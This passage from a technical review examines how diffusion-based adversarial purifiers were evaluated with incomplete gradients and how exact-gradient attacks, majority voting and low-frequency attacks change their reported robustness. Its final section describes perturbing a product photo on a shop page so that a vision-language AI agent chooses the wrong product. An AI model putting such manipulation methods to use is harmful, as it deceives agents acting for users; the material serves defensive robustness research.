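Missing guidance gradients can be much more serious. MimicDiffusion, a purifier from 2024, starts denoising from pure noise instead of a noisy copy of the input, and uses the input only to guide the denoising. The first term of the full gradient is therefore zero, and only the guidance term gives an attacker any information. If the code leaves that term out, the gradient is zero for every pixel and the attack can't make any progress.

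MimicDiffusion reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% under a majority vote when the attack included the guidance gradients. Stricter counting is unlikely to explain the difference, since a majority vote counts an image as robust if the defence classifies it correctly on most runs. MimicDiffusion is a much clearer case than DiffPure of a defence that seemed robust because the attack had no usable gradient.

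The evidence for GDMP is mixed. A relative error above 10,000 means that the incomplete gradient is about 10,000 times as long as the correct one, so the missing terms must cancel almost all of it. Kassis and colleagues call such a gradient essentially meaningless for optimisation and say that all earlier implementations lacked guidance gradients. Yet earlier attacks had already lowered GDMP's robust accuracy to 24.06% (Lee and Kim) and 22.07% (*ADBM*). DiffGrad lowered it to 19.53%, which is within the margin of error of the *ADBM* result.

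Attacks that followed meaningless gradients couldn't have come so close. Lee and Kim backpropagated through their whole surrogate instead of reconstructing the gradient step by step. This method automatically includes the guidance path, as long as the code keeps the second derivatives. So either some earlier attacks included the guidance path in their gradients, or leaving it out weakened complete attacks less than the test on one image suggests.

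### What the theorem proves

Kassis and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why purification should fail. Theorem 3.1 in *DiffBreak* states that an attacker who backpropagates through the purifier optimises the whole denoising process, so that the purifier itself generates images that the classifier gets wrong. This challenges the assumption, common among supporters of the defence, that a diffusion model returns every input to the distribution of natural images, where the classifier works well.

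The proof starts from the expected probability of a wrong label:

Q(x) = E[1 − M(x̂)]

Here x̂ is the purified image, M(x̂) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and the average is over the purifier's noise. If the functions involved are smooth enough, the gradient of this average is the average of the gradients, as in EOT:

∇Q(x) = −E[∇ₓM(x̂)]

The theorem therefore shows that averaging gradients over several runs gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected chance of misclassification. EOT attacks already relied on this.

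The claim that the attack targets the diffusion model "rather than the classifier" depends on how one writes the derivative. The proof first expresses the derivative as a change in the probability of each denoising path, with the classifier's output as a fixed weight, and then as an average over fixed noise draws, in which the chain rule multiplies the classifier's gradient by the purifier's derivative. Both expressions have the same value. The attacker alters the images that the score network receives, not the network's weights, although the theorem describes its parameters as depending on the input.

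The theorem also doesn't establish how far a change within 8/255 can raise Q. A purifier that replaced every input with the same picture would satisfy the theorem, but its gradient would be zero everywhere and no attack could affect its output. Real purifiers shrink the attacker's change without removing it, so only experiments can show how much remains. The theorem doesn't guarantee that PGD will find the best change either, because following the gradient can lead to a point better than its neighbours but far from the best.

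Chen and colleagues found that purified adversarial images still showed the right class, which also counts against the idea that attacks make the purifier generate adversarial images of its own.

### DiffAttack and DiffHammer with better gradients

Kassis and colleagues argue that if ordinary gradients already exploit the purifier, attacks don't need special features to get past it. They report that the special features in DiffAttack and DiffHammer weaken the attack once the gradients are correct.

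Kang and colleagues measured 46.88% robust accuracy for DiffPure under DiffAttack, almost 24 points below its 2022 score under AutoAttack. With DiffGrad, AutoAttack lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.05% without DiffAttack's additional loss. This reduced the gap between the two attacks to about one point, or about three of the 256 images.

Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack again and obtained a weaker result than the original. They saved the final attacked images and purified them afresh, to avoid the bias that comes from counting failures during the attack. All the scores below are robust accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 with the smaller classifier:

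| Defence | Attack | One purification | Average of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Du and colleagues' attack | 45.69 | 42.75 |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 55.49 | 61.57 |
| DDPM-based purifier | Du and colleagues' attack | 40.20 | 35.29 |
| DDPM-based purifier | DiffAttack | 64.70 | 67.65 |

According to Kassis and colleagues, DiffAttack kept the adjoint method for DiffPure, so the ten-point gap under one purification may come from the gradients as well as the loss. For the DDPM-based purifier, DiffAttack used checkpointing and was still over 24 points weaker, so the adjoint method can't explain that gap. Either the additional loss interferes with the attack or DiffAttack's code has some other problem.

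Averaging the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications raised accuracy under DiffAttack but lowered it under Du and colleagues' stronger attack. One would expect this if many of DiffAttack's images fooled the defence on fewer than half the runs, while the stronger attack made more images fool it on over half.

Wang and colleagues had reported that DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's worst-of-10 accuracy to 22.66%, compared with 31.05% for PGD. Kassis and colleagues' AutoAttack reached 17.19% without selecting any draws. The two studies used different images and different numbers of denoising steps, so the five-point difference doesn't establish which algorithm is better. But both PGD and DiffHammer had depended on the faulty surrogate code, and DiffHammer's lead over PGD may disappear once the code is corrected. Wang and colleagues may still be right that averaging over all the draws can lead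 an attack to a poor compromise, but their results are no longer good evidence that this happens against DiffPure.

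## 2025 to 2026: What survives accurate gradients

Purifiers keep some robustness against exact gradients if they purify each image many times and take a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure with 128 votes still classified almost half of the attacked images correctly. Adversarial training does much better at the same perturbation limit. An attack that makes smooth changes under a different limit left DiffPure with almost no robustness. Some newer purifiers have far higher reported scores, but these often still come from tests with approximate gradients.

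### Voting over many copies

Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure and GDMP with AutoAttack and exact gradients, making up to 100 updates per image. They varied the number of purified copies that vote on the label. The results below are for 256 CIFAR-10 images at the 8/255 limit, with the larger classifier:

| Defence | Copies per vote | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
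| DiffPure | 1 | 89.06 | 35.16 |
| DiffPure | 10 | 91.02 | 39.45 |
| DiffPure | 128 | 92.19 | 47.72 |
| GDMP | 1 | 91.80 | 8.59 |
| GDMP | 10 | 92.19 | 16.80 |
| GDMP | 128 | 92.19 | 32.81 |

Robust accuracy rose with the number of copies, even though the attack on the 128-copy vote averaged 128 gradients per update and the other attacks averaged ten. GDMP gained 24 points and DiffPure gained 13, which suggests that GDMP had more images that fooled it on some runs but on fewer than half of them.

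Some of the increase comes from how the attack counts successes. It checks the vote after every update and stops the first time the vote is wrong, so it has up to 100 chances. If the defence misclassifies an altered image on 30% of runs, a vote of ten copies is wrong about 5% of the time, and would almost certainly be wrong at least once in 100 checks. With 128 copies, the chance of any wrong vote in 100 checks would be less than one in a thousand. The ten-copy scores therefore probably understate how well the defence would do against an attacker with one attempt, while the 128-copy scores are much less affected.

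A vote over 128 purified copies gives nearly the same answer every time for most images, so keeping the noise secret matters much less than it does with a single purification. The attacker still has to find one change that fools the classifier on more than half of the copies. For the images that survived, either no such change exists within the limit or the attack failed to find it, and the experiment doesn't show which.

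Under the ten-copy vote, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 72.27% with BPDA and 39.45% with exact gradients, and GDMP's was 53.52% and 16.80%. The attack algorithm, perturbation limit and scoring rule were the same, so the gaps of 33 and 37 points come from the gradients alone. Adding DiffHammer's or DiffAttack's special features to the exact gradients changed DiffPure's score by at most 1.2 points.

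On ImageNet, only eight copies fit on the graphics card at once. Kassis and colleagues measured these scores with eight votes at the 4/255 limit:

| Defence | Classifier | Attack | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | WideResNet-50-2 | AutoAttack | 77.02 | 29.69 |
| DiffPure | DeiT-S | AutoAttack | 77.34 | 32.81 |
| DiffPure | DeiT-S | DiffAttack | 77.34 | 42.21 |
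| GDMP | DeiT-S | AutoAttack | 75.00 | 32.83 |

The 42.21% comes from the weaker of two attacks on the same defence. The stronger attack lowers the upper bound for DiffPure with DeiT-S to 32.81%. In 2022, Nie and colleagues reported 39.25% for an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 and 35.50% for an adversarially trained DeiT-S. The two studies used different images, but DiffPure's original lead on ImageNet seems to have disappeared, even with eight votes.

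### Cost and the comparison with adversarial training

On an NVIDIA A100, Kassis and colleagues purified one CIFAR-10 image in 5.29 seconds using a single copy, 6.54 seconds using ten and 26.53 seconds using 128. The time grows slowly at first because the card purifies the copies in parallel. On ImageNet, one copy took about 7 seconds and eight took about 25. They recommend ten copies for ordinary use on CIFAR-10 and 64 to 128 where security matters more than speed. Using 128 copies fills the card's 40 GB of memory, so each card could classify only about 3,300 images a day.

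An adversarially trained classifier runs the network only once and is more robust at the same limit. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), a paper on a newer purifier, lists two adversarially trained classifiers with the same architecture that Kassis and colleagues used. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the one from 2021 has 69.03% robust accuracy and the one from 2023 has 72.46%. These figures are for PGD, but *ADBM* reported a similar 70.72% for its best adversarially trained classifier under AutoAttack.

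DiffPure with 128 votes is therefore about 25 points behind a classifier from 2023, and the best current classifiers may be further ahead. It is also no more accurate on unaltered images, scoring 92.19% compared with the 2023 classifier's 92.97%. Purification still lets developers avoid retraining the classifier, and it may work better against kinds of change that adversarial training didn't cover.

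### An attack that makes smooth changes

Kassis and colleagues tested that second advantage with their own attack. Attacks under a per-pixel limit tend to change each pixel separately. The result looks like fine noise, which purification is good at hiding. The researchers expected smoother, low-frequency changes, which affect neighbouring pixels in similar ways, to survive better.

A rough calculation shows why a small change in a patch's brightness can survive DiffPure. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, on a scale where a change of 8/255 is about 0.06. The noise is independent for each pixel, so it largely averages out over an area. In a 7 × 7 pixel patch, the average of the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32/7, or about 0.046. Brightening the whole patch by 8/255 shifts its average by more than this, so the change remains detectable. The denoiser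 is also unlikely to remove it, because natural images contain slight variations in brightness too.

The attack is adapted from UnMarker, a method for removing hidden watermarks from images. It passes the image through a series of filters, each of which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Ordinary blurring uses the same weights everywhere. Here the attacker optimises separate weights for each pixel, together with a direct change to the image that the filters then smooth out. The attack minimises:

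classification term + c · max(LPIPS(x, x′) − 0.05, 0)

The classification term falls as the classifier moves away from the correct label. LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a person by comparing the activations they produce inside a trained image network. While the LPIPS distance is below 0.05, the second term, the penalty, is zero and the attack works only on lowering the classification term. Above 0.05, the penalty pushes the image back towards the original. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty, and the attack discards any final image whose distance exceeds 0.05.

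On CIFAR-10 with 128 votes, DiffPure kept 2.73% accuracy with the smaller classifier and 3.13% with the larger one. GDMP kept 0.00% and 0.39%. On ImageNet with eight votes, neither purifier kept more than 0.39%, or one image in 256, with any of three classifiers. Wesego and Rooshenas later ran the attack on a version of DiffPure with a different diffusion model and measured 0.0% accuracy, which gives this result some independent support.

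The drop from 47.72% to 3.13% reflects both a different attack method and a different set of permitted images, so it can't be attributed to a better attack alone. Each score's limit permits some images that the other forbids. A smooth change may alter many pixels by far more than 8/255 and still have a small LPIPS distance, while fine noise within 8/255 may exceed the LPIPS threshold. Both attacks used exact gradients, so the drop also doesn't show how much weak gradients had inflated the earlier scores.

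The LPIPS limit appears to be the looser of the two. When Kassis and colleagues also used the low-frequency attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, apparently with DiffPure in front of it, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0.78%. StAdv, an older attack that shifts pixels, also defeated all their purifiers despite the majority vote, though it visibly distorted the larger ImageNet photographs.

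*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares the two kinds of attack at the same perceptual distance. Its PGD attack at 4/255 produced images with an LPIPS distance of 0.0258, about half the threshold that Kassis and colleagues allowed. At this lower distance, a version of their attack fooled DiffPure on 53.0% of images, compared with 63.6% for PGD. Both attacks took their gradients from a three-step surrogate, so this isn't a repeat of the original experiment, but it suggests that the near-zero scores may be due as much to the looser limit as to the smoothness of the changes.

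Even so, the result weakens the case for purification as general protection. Kassis and colleagues took the 0.05 threshold from earlier work on changes that people don't notice. If that threshold is reasonable, an attacker can defeat these purifiers without visibly damaging the image, whether or not the change fits within 8/255.

### TARO's reported resistance

Wesego and Rooshenas report that their own purifier withstands the low-frequency attack. TARO doesn't add noise once and then denoise the image from start to finish. It adjusts the image in 20 small steps, each towards a target that combines two estimates of the clean image:

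target = u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

The same diffusion model produces both estimates, u_f after adding a little noise and u_c after adding more. The estimate u_c removes more of the attacker's change but also loses detail, which u_f helps to restore. The constant γ controls how much detail comes back and is 1.4 in the main version. Another version, TARO-2-AA, adds a second network trained on examples of adversarial changes.

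Under the low-frequency attack, TARO-2-AA kept 90.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, only about 2.5 points less than on unaltered images. The attack made 100 updates and averaged 20 gradients per update, but the test used only 64 images, repeated three times. Wesego and Rooshenas don't state how they computed the gradients for this test, which is a serious omission because gradients through this kind of purifier are easy to compute incorrectly.

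The difficulty is that each purification step is itself based on a gradient:

z(k + 1) = z(k) − η∇G(z(k))

Here z(k) is the image after k steps, η is the step size, and G measures how unnatural the image looks to the purifier. The derivative of this step is:

I − ηH

where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of G. As with guided purifiers, the software doesn't track these second derivatives by default. It then treats ∇G as a constant and H vanishes, leaving only the identity. The attacker is then using BPDA without realising it.

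Wesego and Rooshenas describe this error and demonstrate its effect on CLIPure, a 2025 purifier with reported robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% for its two versions. When they kept the second derivatives, AutoAttack reduced both accuracies to 0.0% at the same 8/255 limit. Like MimicDiffusion, CLIPure had appeared robust because the attack's gradients were incomplete.

The main tests of TARO don't use the full gradient either. The PGD attack makes 20 updates and replaces the derivative of the 20-step purification with a one-step approximation. Under this attack, TARO-2, the version without the extra network, had 88.27% robust accuracy. A separate test on 128 images used AutoAttack with gradients through the whole purification, and robust accuracy fell to 71.09%. AutoAttack has often been weaker than PGD against randomised purifiers, so PGD with full gradients might lower it further.

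TARO-2-AA did better, with 86.91% under the approximate attack and 87.50% under AutoAttack with full gradients. This is the best evidence that it is more robust than earlier purifiers, but it also needs a PGD test with full gradients.

Wesego and Rooshenas also tested whether TARO's robustness came from its code deliberately blocking gradients through the target. Accuracy fell by less than two points when they removed the block, but they again used the one-step approximation, so the check can't show what an attacker with full gradients would find. They also gave TARO-2-AA low-frequency images designed to fool DiffPure. It classified 94.7% of them correctly, which shows only that changes made for one purifier don't necessarily fool another.

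The 90.10% score should therefore count as provisional. If the low-frequency attack used the one-step approximation, the score may mostly reflect a poor gradient. Repeating the attack with full gradients would help settle this, as would testing whether accuracy falls towards zero as the LPIPS limit grows.

### How developers test purifiers now

Some developers of purifiers have adopted exact gradients. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests its purifier, which is meant to preserve image content, with 200 PGD updates and 20 exact gradients per update. It uses AutoAttack, also with full gradients, for comparisons with adversarial training. *NADD* (2026) warns that the adjoint method can overstate robust accuracy and tests its purifier on 512 images with both PGD and BPDA, averaging over 20 runs. The evaluation of SSNI, a 2025 purifier that chooses a noise level for each image, still relied on surrogate gradients.

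BPDA is still used as a main test. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% accuracy for its purifier under a 20-step BPDA attack, compared with 39.16% for the previous best. The purifier can move an image by at most two to three times the attacker's ℓ2 budget. The identity function may therefore be a better substitute for this purifier than for DiffPure, though staying close to the input doesn't guarantee that the purifier's derivative is close to the identity's.

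*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that BPDA fails against diffusion purifiers because they are far from the identity function, and its attack results fit this explanation. The tests used adversarial images made with a three-step diffusion purifier to attack other defences at the 4/255 limit. With BPDA, the images fooled a simple averaging filter 77.6% of the time, JPEG compression 54.2% and DiffPure 15.8%. When the attack used the three-step purifier's real derivative instead of the identity, the success rate against DiffPure rose to 63.6%, so even a very short diffusion purifier provides a much more useful derivative than the identity does.

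The same questions now arise outside image classification. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) defends software that distinguishes real from synthetic speech. The defence first purifies the recording lightly and checks how much the detector's score changes. If the change is large, it treats the recording as adversarial and purifies it more heavily. Otherwise, it passes the original recording to the detector.

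Most of their tests assume an attacker who knows the detector but not the purifier. They also report that the defence holds up against an attacker who knows about the purifier. The threshold makes that attack harder to design, because a yes-or-no decision has no useful derivative. An attacker could instead try to fool the detector while keeping the score change small, so that the recording skips the heavier purification.

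### Purifying web pages for AI agents

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) uses exact gradients to test purifiers on a new kind of input. An AI agent running Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that processes images and text, looks at a shop's web page and chooses one of five products. The attacker alters the photograph of a wrong product so that the agent picks it.

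The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 64/255, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, but only within that one photograph. People can see changes of this size, though two annotators could still identify the products. Because the task and limit are different, the scores aren't comparable with DiffPure's on CIFAR-10.

Lin and colleagues compared an attacker who doesn't know about the defence with one who optimises the image through it. They used checkpointing to compute exact gradients through the diffusion purifiers and BPDA only for JPEG compression. On 60 pages, the agent chose the right product this often:

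| Defence | Attacker doesn't know the defence (%) | Attacker optimises through it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, four denoising steps | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| The same with more noise | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| Purification with one fixed noise level | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 40.0 | 8.3 |

Divide-and-Conquer, a 2025 purifier, adds more noise to the parts of the image where the model's attention is highest. Its original version takes 200 denoising steps. Lin and colleagues found that four steps were about as robust against an attacker unaware of the defence, and cut the time to purify a page once from 45.57 seconds to 1.05. This fits the earlier finding that DiffPure's long denoising run made it harder to evaluate without making it more robust.

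Some of the attacks designed without accounting for the purifier made smooth, low-frequency changes to the photograph. Divide-and-Conquer purification left a median of 91% of the energy of these changes in place, yet the agent usually chose correctly. A change can therefore survive purification without fooling the model, especially if the attacker didn't account for the purifier.

Smooth, low-frequency changes caused more trouble for SSNI, which is supposed to add more noise to images that look adversarial. On photographs with these changes, its estimated noise level rose by only about 1%. Across all the attacks designed without accounting for the purifier, the agent chose correctly on 56.7% of pages with SSNI, compared with 75.0% with a fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on unaltered pages by the same amount.

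Lin and colleagues describe their scores against the informed attacker as upper bounds, and their checks support this. The main attack made 60 updates, each using two gradients. On 20 pages, they extended the attack to 180 updates and added a restart. Accuracy fell by another 15 points with the fixed noise level and by another 2.5 points with four-step Divide-and-Conquer.

In another check on ten pages, they raised the limit to 128/255, half the full brightness range. The agent still chose correctly on 30% of pages with Divide-and-Conquer and 35% with the fixed noise level. An attack with that much freedom should succeed almost every time, so it probably failed to find effective changes even with exact gradients.
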